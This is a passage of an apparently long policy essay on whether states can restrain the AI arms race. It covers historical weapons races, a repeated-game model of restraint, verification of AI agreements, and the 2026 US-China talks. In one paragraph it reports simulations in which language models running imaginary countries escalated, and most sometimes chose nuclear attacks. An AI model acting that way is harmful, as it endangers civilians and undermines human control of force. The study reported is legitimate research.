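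Many of the accidents harmed people outside the race. An American nuclear test in the Pacific in 1954 was two and a half times as powerful as its designers predicted, and its fallout reached the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat. In 1966 an American bomber broke up over Palomares, in Spain, and two of its hydrogen bombs scattered plutonium on the ground.

The first treaties covered what each side could check from a distance. A 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the air, under water and in space, where they are hard to hide. In 1972 the two governments froze their numbers of missile launchers, which satellites could count. Later treaties also limited warheads and needed inspectors. New START, signed in 2010, allowed each side 18 inspections a year and 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). Inspections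 stopped during the pandemic in 2020, the war in Ukraine prevented them from resuming, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986. By January 2026 it had 12,187, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. Treaties explain only part of the decline, because the Cold War also ended. The nuclear race slowed for about 30 years but has not ended, and SIPRI expects the total to start rising again. China, with about 620 warheads, is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country. In November 2026 the American, Chinese and Russian leaders agreed to talk about nuclear risks but did not agree to any limits, Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*.

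### Poison gas, 1915–1918

On 22 April 1915 the German army released chlorine along about five miles of front near Ypres, in Belgium. Armies turned to gas because they were short of shells and wanted to break the deadlock in the trenches, according to *Overall View of Chemical and Biochemical Weapons*. *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* calls the attack a clear violation of the Hague agreements, which Germany had accepted before the war. But the best-known Hague ban covered gas-filled projectiles, and the Germans had released the chlorine from cylinders.

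The surprise won Germany some ground, but the advantage was short-lived. British soldiers had crude cotton masks by 3 May, and the British army released chlorine of its own at Loos on 25 September. France, Russia, Austria-Hungary, Italy and the United States also adopted gas weapons. The armies used about 125,000 tons of chemical agents, which killed about 90,000 people and injured 1.3 million, according to the medical review *Trauma-toxicology*. Gas never restored a war of movement, and no army gained a lasting advantage from it, though every army had to spend money on it and fight in masks.

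Armies that were slow to protect themselves against gas in the First World War suffered for it. By the usual, rough estimate, more than half of those killed by gas were Russian, partly because Russia was late in supplying good masks. Gas also drifted back over the troops who released it, as happened to the British at Loos and to the Germans at Hulluch in April 1916.

The armies stopped using gas when the war ended. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned its use but let states keep stockpiles. In the Second World War the main powers did not use gas against each other's armies in Europe, probably because each feared retaliation. Italy had used it in Ethiopia in 1935–36, and Japan used it in China, both against opponents who could not retaliate with gas.

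Since 1997 the Chemical Weapons Convention has banned possession of chemical weapons and provided for inspections of chemical plants. Chlorine remains an everyday industrial chemical, so inspectors have to check what a factory does with it. By 2023 the members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, although Syria had continued to use chemical weapons after it joined.

### Biological weapons

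President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969. His advisers considered them slow and unpredictable. The United States also had nuclear weapons, so it had little to gain from developing a cheap weapon that poorer countries might copy.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned possession of biological weapons but included no inspections. The Soviet Union would not accept inspectors, and some Western officials thought the weapons too unreliable for cheating to matter much. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded its secret programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. It hid much of the programme inside Biopreparat, an organisation that officially did civilian work such as making vaccines. Some Soviet scientists later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too.

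In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments suspected a leak but did not learn how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was until a senior Soviet scientist defected in 1989. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed and ordered an end to it.

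The United States suffered no visible harm from giving up a whole class of weapons while its main rival secretly expanded its own stock of them. This was partly luck, because the two countries never went to war, and nobody knows what would have happened if they had.

### Supersonic airliners

Britain and France agreed in 1962 to build Concorde, an airliner that could fly at twice the speed of sound. In June 1963, within days of the American airline Pan Am taking options on Concorde, President Kennedy announced an American competitor. The Soviet Union was also building a supersonic airliner. Supporters of the American aircraft forecast hundreds of sales and warned that without it the United States would lose its lead in aviation.

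The prototypes were public, so governments knew roughly how far ahead their rivals were, but they knew much less about whether anyone would buy the aircraft. The American government did test how people would react to the noise. In 1964 it subjected Oklahoma City to more than 1,200 sonic booms over six months, and about a quarter of residents said they could not learn to live with them.

Congress stopped funding Boeing's supersonic airliner in March 1971 because of its cost, its noise and the damage it might do to the atmosphere. Boeing laid off thousands of workers, but the wider loss to the country was small. Only 14 Concordes went into airline service, all with British Airways and Air France. The Soviet Tu-144 crashed at the Paris Air Show in 1973, killing all six crew members and eight people on the ground, and later carried passengers for only about seven months. Boeing's 747, which was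 slower and cheaper, entered service in 1970 and sold very well.

Concorde gave British and French companies practice in working together, and some people credit it with helping Airbus, which became Boeing's main rival. A country can gain something from a project that fails commercially, but Concorde cost £1 billion or more, which was a lot to pay for that experience.

### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

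In 1982 Japan's industry ministry began a ten-year project to build computers that would reason logically and understand ordinary language. In a 1983 book, the American computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned that Japan might take over as the leader in computing. The same year, Britain started a £350 million research programme and the Pentagon started one that it expected to cost about $1 billion.

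The Japanese project spent around $400 million and produced working machines that hardly anyone wanted. It depended on specialised hardware, and ordinary computers improved fast enough to overtake it. In 1992 the ministry gave the software away. The Pentagon's programme also missed its main goals, although it paid for some useful research.

Foreign governments had good reason to worry about Japanese competition in memory chips, but they worried about reasoning machines instead. Japanese companies were taking over the market for memory chips, and Intel stopped making them in 1985. The ministry's plan to build reasoning machines was much harder to judge than chip sales, and governments treated its ambitions as a forecast.

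### The Prussian needle gun

Prussia's needle gun better supports the fear of falling behind. The Prussian army adopted the rifle in 1841. A soldier loaded it at the breech, the rear end of the barrel, so he could reload lying down and fire several times as fast as a man with a muzzle-loader. Gas leaking from the breech could burn his face, but the danger was mainly to the user.

Austria saw the rifle used in 1864, when it fought alongside Prussia against Denmark. But its officers still preferred bayonet charges and feared that men with faster rifles would waste ammunition, and the army was short of money. In July 1866 Prussia beat Austria at Königgrätz, in a war that lasted seven weeks. The Austrian side lost about 44,000 men in the battle, half of them taken prisoner, and the Prussian side lost about 9,000.

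Austria had failed to adopt a technology that was 25 years old and not secret. It began converting its rifles to load from the back the following year. But rifles only partly explain Prussia's victory, since Prussia also had better staff work and made better use of railways. France lost to Prussia in the war that began in 1870, even though its rifle outranged the needle gun.

### The cases compared

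| | Could rivals count it? | Cost of coming second | Time to copy | Who bore accidents | Civil uses | What ended the race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needle gun | Yes | Very high for Austria | About a year, once Austria tried | The user's soldiers | Hunting rifles | Every major army adopted breech-loaders |
| Battleships | Yes, but not future output | High for Britain, low for Germany | Under 3 years | Sailors | Few | Germany turned to its army |
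| Poison gas | Poorly | High without masks, otherwise low | 5 months | Troops on both sides | Many, for the chemicals | The end of the war, later a ban |
| Nuclear weapons | Poorly until satellites | Low for a state that could retaliate | 4 years | Own citizens and outsiders | Power and medicine | Treaties and the Soviet collapse, for a time |
| Biological weapons | No | None visible | Unclear | People near laboratories | Vaccines and medicine | US withdrawal, then Soviet collapse |
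| Supersonic airliners | Yes | Low | Rivals built at the same time | Passengers, crew and people below | Almost entirely civil | Lack of buyers |
| Fifth Generation | Budgets, not results | Low | Rivals funded their own research | Nobody | Almost entirely civil | The project missed its market |
| AI adoption | Users and contracts, not quality | Low in offices, high in cyber defence and some weapons | Months for models, years for habits | Own troops and foreign civilians, possibly rivals | Nearly everything | It has not ended |

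Fear of falling behind rested on bad estimates in 1909, around 1960 and in the early 1980s. Some of those who made or spread the estimates stood to gain from them, including a political opposition, an air force and a boastful Soviet leader. Rivals' progress in AI may be exaggerated for similar reasons, since companies sell to frightened governments and officials cite rivals to defend their budgets. But American officials have also underestimated a rival. The first Soviet atomic bomb came sooner than they expected, and the Soviet missile build-up of the 1960s and secret biological weapons programme were larger than they expected. This record is a reason to distrust confident estimates of a rival's strength, whether high or low.

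Those that withdrew from a race with little harm had something else to rely on. Germany had its army and submarines, the United States had nuclear weapons when it renounced biological ones, and Boeing had the 747. Austria's infantry had nothing to make up for its slow-loading rifles. A government that delays using AI in its offices can have people keep doing the paperwork, at least for a while, but one that delays it in cyber defence may have no good substitute if attackers are already using AI.

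Limits held best where each side could see whether the other was complying, as with test explosions and missile launchers. The convention on biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union broke it on a huge scale. But visibility was not enough by itself. The Hague agreements did not stop Germany from using gas in 1915, even though everyone could see the breach. In the Second World War, the main powers held back from using gas, without any inspections, because they expected the other side to retaliate in kind. A limit seems to need both a way to notice a breach and a reason to fear the response.

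Seven cases are too few to establish any of this firmly, and they are not a random sample. Several are famous because the fears turned out to be silly, and a list with more wars of conquest would include many more laggards that suffered, as China did after missing early industrialisation. States also tend to withdraw from a race when they have little to lose by it, so the small losses of those that withdrew don't show that a state that chose to keep racing could have stopped with as little harm.

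### Why AI is not like the bomb

People on both sides of the argument about racing compare AI to nuclear weapons. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended developing artificial general intelligence through a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Arbel and Tokson, who oppose racing, write that deploying a superintelligent system before anyone can reliably control it would be like stockpiling nuclear weapons before learning how to prevent accidental detonations.

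The comparison between AI and nuclear weapons is weakest when it comes to counting what each state has. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that nuclear technology needs facilities that outsiders can observe and is used in only a small part of the economy. Military and civilian AI are often the same software, so inspectors would have to look deep into a country's military and economic secrets. The difference is one of degree, because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. But a country has only a handful of such plants, while almost any office may contain AI.

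AI also differs from nuclear weapons in who owns it. In 1946 Congress gave the American government a monopoly over the material for atomic bombs. Private companies built today's leading AI models and sell them to the public, and the Pentagon is one of many customers. An agreement between governments would therefore have to bind companies too. Arbel and Tokson add that models in companies' networked data centres are easier to steal than nuclear secrets in classified government facilities. Soviet spies stole the design of an atomic bomb, but the Soviet Union still needed years to build the reactors and factories to make one. Someone who steals an AI model needs only enough suitable chips to run it.

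Countries would also lose far more by giving up AI than by giving up nuclear weapons. Germany and Japan became rich without nuclear weapons, but a government that renounced AI would lose translation, fraud detection and many other civilian uses. The ban on chemical weapons is a better precedent. Governments banned chlorine as a weapon but kept it for treating water, and they could similarly ban particular uses of AI. Violations would be harder to detect, however, because software doesn't produce a visible cloud as chlorine gas does.

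Nuclear rivals could also reach a point where they had enough weapons. Once a state was sure that it could retaliate, another hundred missiles added little to its safety. Software that finds targets or guides drones has no obvious equivalent point, because its value in battle depends on how good the enemy's software is. Armies also use AI constantly, while no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Constant use should reveal faults sooner, though those faults may kill people before anyone corrects them.

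Verity Harding, who directs a project on AI and geopolitics at Cambridge University, prefers to compare AI with the space race. In Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, she says the space race shows how diplomacy can turn a dangerous rivalry into shared rules. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 supports this, since Washington and Moscow agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit two years before the first Moon landing. But neither country badly needed weapons there, because missiles on the ground worked better. Governments already benefit from AI, so they would find limits on it harder to accept.

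Nuclear weapons still matter to the AI race because the United States and China both have them. James Fearon, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that even very advanced AI would not let a state safely destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces. The attacker could never test such a strike realistically, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons or disconnect them from networks. If Fearon is right, neither country would risk invasion merely by adopting AI more slowly than the other. States without nuclear weapons, such as Ukraine, do not have this protection.

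Karl Mueller warns in the same collection that leaders could attack because they falsely believe a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage. In 1961 the highest American estimate of Soviet launchers was about 30 times the likely true number. The United States corrected that mistake within months using satellite photographs, but such photographs show little about a rival's software.

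## Whether agreements between states can end the race

In the worked example, two states that both hold their speed of adoption at 2 each get a payoff of 2, while two that race at 8 each get −16. A state that races while its rival holds back gets 20. If the states face this choice only once, each has a strong incentive to break a promise of restraint, and no court will punish it for doing so. But the United States and China will have to deal with each other for decades, so each will have chances to punish the other for breaking a promise.

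### Promises that enforce themselves

Suppose the two states play the game once a year. Each promises to stay at speed 2 until it sees the other break the promise, and to race at speed 8 from then on. The threat is believable because 8 is a state's best speed when the other is racing. A cheater gets 20 instead of 2 in the first year, a gain of 18, and −16 instead of 2 in each later year, a loss of 18.

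Whether cheating pays depends on how much a government cares about later years. Let δ be the value of a payoff next year compared with the same payoff this year. Keeping the promise is then worth

2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ)

and cheating is worth

20 − 16δ/(1 − δ)

A government does equally well by keeping or breaking the agreement when it values next year half as much as this year (δ = 0.5). If it values next year more than that, it does better by keeping its word.

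This is harder than it sounds, because δ measures more than patience. A leader who cares only about results while in office and has a 40% chance of losing office each year has a δ of at most 0.6. A government that expects a war soon also has a low δ, because the war would end the agreement anyway.

Cheating is more tempting if the rival is slow to notice. If the rival takes L years to notice, the cheater gets 20 in each of those years, and restraint holds only if δ^L ≥ 0.5.

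| Years before the rival notices | Lowest δ at which restraint holds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.84 |
| 8 | 0.92 |
| 17 | 0.96 |

Seventeen years is about how long the Soviet Union hid the size of its biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 convention.

Verification shortens the time a state takes to notice that its rival is cheating. A government with a δ of 0.8 would cheat if its rival needed four years to notice, but not if inspectors cut that to three. Verification also protects the honest state, which gets −34 instead of −16 in every year that its rival cheats undetected.

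Inspectors don't have to catch every cheater. If they catch a cheater with probability p each year, restraint holds when δ ≥ 1/(1 + p). For a government with a δ of 0.9, a one-in-nine chance each year is enough. False alarms are a bigger problem than this formula suggests. If inspectors wrongly accused an honest state in 5% of years, and each accusation set off a permanent race, the agreement would probably collapse within 14 years. A milder punishment would let the agreement survive a false alarm. Two years of racing followed by a return to restraint would deter any government with a δ of at least 0.62, provided its rival notices cheating within a year.

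The argument fails if a state can win the race permanently with a single burst of effort, because the loser then cannot retaliate later. This is a serious worry with superintelligence, but a much smaller one with planning software or translation, where a rival can catch up.

### What an inspector could see

Inspectors usually check compliance with an arms treaty by measuring something physical. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how experts built equipment that could tell the two apart by the neutrons they emitted. Fujimoto and Benz argue that no equivalent test exists for AI, because researchers still cannot look inside a model and prove to everyone's satisfaction what it will do.

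Inspectors under the same treaty counted missiles, read serial numbers and watched crews destroy the banned ones. *The GPT Dilemma* (2024) points out that armies can easily change the software in a weapon, so an inspector who approved one version could not be sure the army was still using it.

Data centres are easier to monitor because they are large and use a lot of electricity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would gather nearly all AI chips into monitored sites. Intelligence agencies probably already know where the largest data centres are. Smaller ones are harder to find, and the draft relies partly on each government to gather the chips from its own. Even at a known site, inspectors would have trouble telling what the chips were being used for. Nuclear inspectors can tell power station fuel from bomb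 material by measuring how enriched the uranium is, but *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that forbidden computing leaves no such trace.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six ways around this problem, based on earlier research and 18 interviews with experts:

- security features inside the chips that record what the chips do
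- taps on the connections between chips, so that inspectors can compare the traffic with what the state declared
- sensors such as power meters, which help inspectors check whether the declared jobs account for all the computing at a site
- protected channels for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- spying

Whistleblowing, interviews and spying need little preparation, but it is unclear how well they would work. The Soviet biological weapons programme stayed largely secret for years despite its huge staff. Inspectors could learn more from the chip features, taps and sensors, but Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around them until engineers solve several hard problems.

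All six methods are for work that uses thousands of advanced chips for months. Training a leading model takes that much computing, and running a chatbot for millions of staff might too, but much military adoption does not. For example, a Ukrainian company sells a $300 guidance module that fits inside a drone, and measuring power use will not detect it.

Inspection also exposes secrets. To confirm that a targeting system always waits for a person's approval, an inspector would have to study its software, and could then learn how to fool it. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman, whom Katzke and Futerman cite, argue that this tradeoff is a main reason arms control fails. A state needs to see enough of its rival's forces to be sure of compliance, but the rival won't agree to show so much that it becomes vulnerable. Katzke and Futerman conclude that arms control for AI in general is unlikely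 to succeed. They are more hopeful about limits on developing superintelligence, because they think states could accept a worse tradeoff there.

Carefully designed inspections can reduce the exposure. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that inspectors visit only the largest data centres and examine a few randomly chosen chips or racks, to see whether anyone has tampered with remote monitoring equipment. They would not need to see the models. This works for data centres, but not for weapons whose software is what inspectors need to check.

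### Which limits a rival could check

Governments could limit the development of AI, ban particular uses of it, or agree on how to behave when something goes wrong. This table ranks five possible limits, from the easiest to check to the hardest.

| Limit | Example | What a rival could check | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Hotlines, warnings of incidents, shared testing methods | Whether warnings arrive and officials answer calls | Incidents that nobody reports |
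| Development | A cap on the computing used to train a model | Chips, buildings and power use | What the chips compute, and hidden sites |
| Nuclear command | A person must decide on any nuclear launch | Published doctrine and what spies learn | The launch system itself |
| Autonomous weapons | A person must approve each attack | Exercises and captured weapons | A software change made the day before a battle |
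| Planning and office work | A slower timetable for new software | Public contracts, where they exist | Almost everything else |

Agreements on conduct are the easiest to check, but they do the least to slow the race. Suppose shared warnings and testing methods halved the accident harm in the worked example, so that d fell from 2 to 1. Each state would then race slightly faster, at 9 instead of 8, because speed would be less dangerous. Both would still be better off, with −4.5 each instead of −16, so such an agreement is well worth having even though it doesn't end the race.

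A limit that nobody can inspect may hold if each side wants to keep it anyway. No state will show a rival its nuclear launch systems, but few leaders want a machine that could start a nuclear war by mistake. Fujimoto and Benz describe an experiment in which researchers put five language models in charge of imaginary countries. All five escalated early on, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear attacks. A later study of 12 newer models had similar results. These were simulations, and the models are now old, so they are poor evidence of how often a current system would do the same, but a leader can want a person in charge without knowing the precise rate.

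States have less self-interest in keeping an agreement on autonomous weapons, because an army may gain by removing the person who approves attacks. It could also do so soon after the inspectors left.

Fujimoto and Benz conclude that it may be too early for arms control for AI. Negotiations take years, and the technology may have changed by the time they finish. For now, Fujimoto and Benz favour confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation instead of limits.

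### Declarations and who stayed out of them

The United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in The Hague in February 2023. The declaration, which is not legally binding, calls for armies to use AI within "a responsible human chain of command and control" and to obey the laws of war. The Pentagon's news service reported that 47 states had endorsed it (Vergun, *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*). Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea had endorsed it but China had not, according to the South China Morning Post.

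The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), published by RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, gives the number of states that endorsed each summit's document.

| Summit | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
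| Seoul, 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, 2026 | 40 of the 85 attending | No | No |

The document from A Coruña, in Spain, has 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI weapons, thorough testing, and sharing information about national oversight "where consistent with national security". That exception would let a government withhold almost anything. Even so, only 35 states signed on the day, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026).

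The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma", because they want responsible limits but don't want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries do. That would explain why a state might refuse a binding treaty, but it explains less well why a state would refuse a document that binds nobody. Delegates also mentioned poor relations between the United States and its European allies as a reason. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* gives a commentator's view that China objected to vague phrases such as "responsible use" and feared that the rules would preserve the lead of the countries that adopted AI first.

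President Biden and Xi Jinping reached a narrower understanding in Peru in November 2024, when they affirmed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but it included no way to check compliance. A year later, RSIS reports, every nuclear-armed state opposed or abstained on a UN General Assembly resolution about the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons. The A Coruña document also left out a recommendation from the summits' expert commission for a binding agreement on human control of nuclear launches. Nuclear powers seem willing to state the principle of human control themselves but not to let other countries turn it into a rule.

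Promises of restraint change nothing in a prisoner's dilemma, but in a trust game they could persuade each side that the other will hold back. Even then, a government should be careful about believing them. In the earlier game between two armies, an army that plans to rush an untested system into the field gets 2 if its rival tests and only 1 if its rival also rushes, so even an army that plans to rush has a reason to promise restraint.

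### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The United States and China held an AI dialogue in September 2026, around the time of Xi's visit to Washington. In *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, Roytburg (2026) calls it their first, although Biden administration officials had discussed AI with Chinese officials in Geneva in 2024. Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to a White House fact sheet quoted in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026).

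In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the channel between the US and China would let either side warn the other promptly about serious incidents. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), the Russian state outlet Sputnik's report of his speech, said the two countries also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

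The countries' armed forces are also working on crisis communication. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the September summit produced a plan for a memorandum on preventing military crises. A working group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, its fourth meeting according to the Chinese defence ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The two militaries also meet regularly to review rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft. Those rules are a useful precedent for AI because they govern how forces behave near each other without limiting how many ships either side has.

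Either side can stop answering a hotline, even in a crisis, when it is most needed. Beijing suspended a military hotline in August 2022, during the crisis that followed a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives. The two countries agreed to restore it in November 2023 but made little use of it, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. An AI incident channel would be more useful if the governments agreed to keep it open during political disputes.

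On 19 November Trump and Xi met again, in Shenzhen. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. China's state news agency reported more vaguely that Xi had told Trump the countries should work together to ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. The two governments would have to decide which operations count as major and how much a person must do.

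Those definitions affect what the agreement would prevent. American officials say that people kept final authority over targets in the war with Iran, so Bessent's version of the agreement would have allowed the strike on the school in Minab. The rule would forbid a machine from starting a war by itself, which is valuable, but it would not require the person who approves a target to have time to check it.

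Trump and Xi also held a summit with Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen that day, where the three leaders promised the talks on nuclear risks but set no timetable. Putin acknowledged that their declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would have to comply with it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

### Autonomous weapons and the newest proposals

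Two days after the Shenzhen meeting, governments in Geneva agreed to spend two years developing an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. They had been discussing these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose members decide by consensus. A majority wanted binding rules, but the United States and Russia opposed them. The text says "develop" because some delegations would not accept "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

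The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity. It wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricts the rest. In October, 163 states had voted in a UN committee to negotiate an agreement, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). These states could write a treaty without the major military powers, but it would not restrain the armies that are adopting the weapons fastest.

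Other proposals in November were broader. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* reports that the call includes promises of outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

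António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for countries to agree within a year on a global AI framework with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. He had earlier wanted a treaty on autonomous weapons by the end of 2026, a deadline governments will miss. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to win support for a "Manchester Compact", which his office says would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. The G20 includes the United States, China and Russia, so he can at least put the proposal to the countries that matter most.

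None of these texts would limit how fast a government adopts AI. Most set limits on conduct, which are the easiest to agree on and to check. The restrictions on use are either vague, as in the Shenzhen understanding, or years away, as in the Geneva instrument.

### Whether it takes a disaster

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the British think tank Chatham House, that better summits won't end the deadlock. The United States has most of the leading companies and can regulate them itself, so it gains little from letting foreigners constrain them. China cannot accept outside access to its companies' confidential models and training methods. Smaller countries are reluctant to push for strict rules because they worry about losing access to AI.

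They expect rapid progress only after a crisis that makes doing nothing too damaging. The Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986 led to international agreements on nuclear safety, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to new rules for banks. They advise preparing now by drafting treaties that governments could adopt quickly, agreeing on which risks are unacceptable, and building private channels between officials and between experts.

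The advice is sound whether or not the prediction is right, because drafting a treaty takes little effort. One problem with the prediction is that a shock can also speed up a race, as the launch of Sputnik did when it frightened Americans into building more missiles. Another is that nine months after the strike on Minab, the United States still opposed binding rules on autonomous weapons. Perhaps Minab was the wrong sort of crisis, because AI's share of the blame is unclear and the victims were not American or Chinese. Chernobyl and the financial crisis endangered both governments only in the loose sense that the damage crossed borders. An AI failure that harmed both the United States and China would be a better test of the prediction.

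The talks between the United States and China also show that some kinds of agreement do not require a major crisis. This is consistent with Wilkinson and colleagues, who think limited coordination is possible in narrow areas, since an incident channel is a very narrow agreement.

Other sceptics expect states to cheat. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars on evading inspectors. That is a good argument against relying on promises, but it doesn't show that agreements are useless, because in the repeated game a moderate chance of being caught is enough to deter a patient state. Adoption that nobody can inspect is a harder problem, because p is close to zero and δ would have to be close to 1 for an agreement to hold.

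Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more optimistic. They argue that cooperation, perhaps with some deterrence, would bring most of the benefits governments hope to gain by racing to artificial general intelligence, with far less risk. Their case depends on the race risking a catastrophe, which they define as something comparable to the deaths of at least 100 million people. A danger that large gives rivals a strong shared interest in avoiding it.

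Ordinary adoption is less dangerous, which weakens that shared interest, but being cheated is less dangerous too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that losing a race is much less frightening if the winner can't dominate everyone else, because the loser may catch up. A government could therefore try restraint on one kind of system and abandon it if its rival does not reciprocate. Doing the same with a technology that might give the winner permanent control would be a much bigger gamble.

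### Deterrence and export controls

Some strategists would rather threaten rivals than negotiate with them. The best-known proposal is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which Hendrycks and colleagues put forward in 2025 and named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In Fujimoto and Benz's summary, if a state made an aggressive bid to dominate AI, its rivals would sabotage the bid before it could succeed, and the threat of sabotage would deter states from trying.

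One advantage of sabotage over a treaty is that the target doesn't have to consent. But a state still has to see what its rival is doing before it can decide to attack, so secrecy weakens the threat of sabotage just as it weakens inspection. The state also needs something to hit, which is easier to find when the target is a huge data centre than when it is an army's software, which may run on thousands of separate machines. And since armies adopt AI gradually, there is no clear moment at which a rival has gone too far. A state that attacked too early or by mistake could start the war it was trying to prevent.

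The repeated game already includes a milder form of deterrence, in which each state holds back because the other would respond by racing. Fear of retaliation probably limited the use of gas in the Second World War in much the same way. This threat is safer than sabotage, and it supports an agreement instead of replacing one. It works only if a state can detect its rival's cheating and the rival cares about what happens next.

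Export controls slow the rival directly. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese organisations rent. According to The Straits Times, Bessent said China's own chip industry was "probably many years behind". If so, the controls could limit how many models China trains and how many agents its government can run at once.

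Export controls do much less to stop an army from using models that already exist. The Chinese military has asked for systems based on DeepSeek's models, and it can run many of these on modest hardware. Controls also affect harmless uses. Baker and colleagues note that the United States restricts chip exports to more than a dozen countries, and suggest that it could allow more sales if it could verify how buyers used the chips. American companies would earn more, and Washington could still prevent the chips from being used for forbidden military work.

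That suggestion could turn export controls into a bargaining tool, with China accepting monitoring in return for better chips. China might refuse, since the monitoring would reveal part of what its companies do. The offer would also lose value as Chinese chips improved. Bessent said Chinese buyers were already ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced they can buy with a licence, as China tries to build its own supply. The United States would have little say over the security features in Chinese chips and would find them harder to count.

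## Whether oversight inside a state can slow the race

A government can inspect its own software even when it can't inspect a rival's. Legislatures, testing offices, auditors, courts and the officials who write contracts can all check how their state uses AI without first needing a treaty. How much they can slow the race depends on why the state is hurrying.

### What oversight changes in the worked example

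The worked example assumed that the officials who choose the speed of adoption count all the harm accidents do to their own country. Real officials may not, because a manager gets credit for meeting a deadline now, while soldiers bear the risk later. If officials ignore accidents, an extra unit of speed seems to them to be worth 10 (6 in direct benefit and 4 in standing) before they subtract the drawbacks of hurrying, which grow with speed. They therefore choose a speed of 10 instead of 8. If both states do this, each gets 60 in direct benefit and 0 in standing, then loses 50 from hurrying and 40 from accidents, for a total of −30.

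Oversight that makes officials take into account the harm to their own side brings the speed back to 8. The table gives A's payoff first, then B's.

| | B has no oversight (speed 10) | B has oversight (speed 8) |
|---|---|---|
| A has no oversight (speed 10) | −30, −30 | −18, −28 |
| A has oversight (speed 8) | −28, −18 | −16, −16 |

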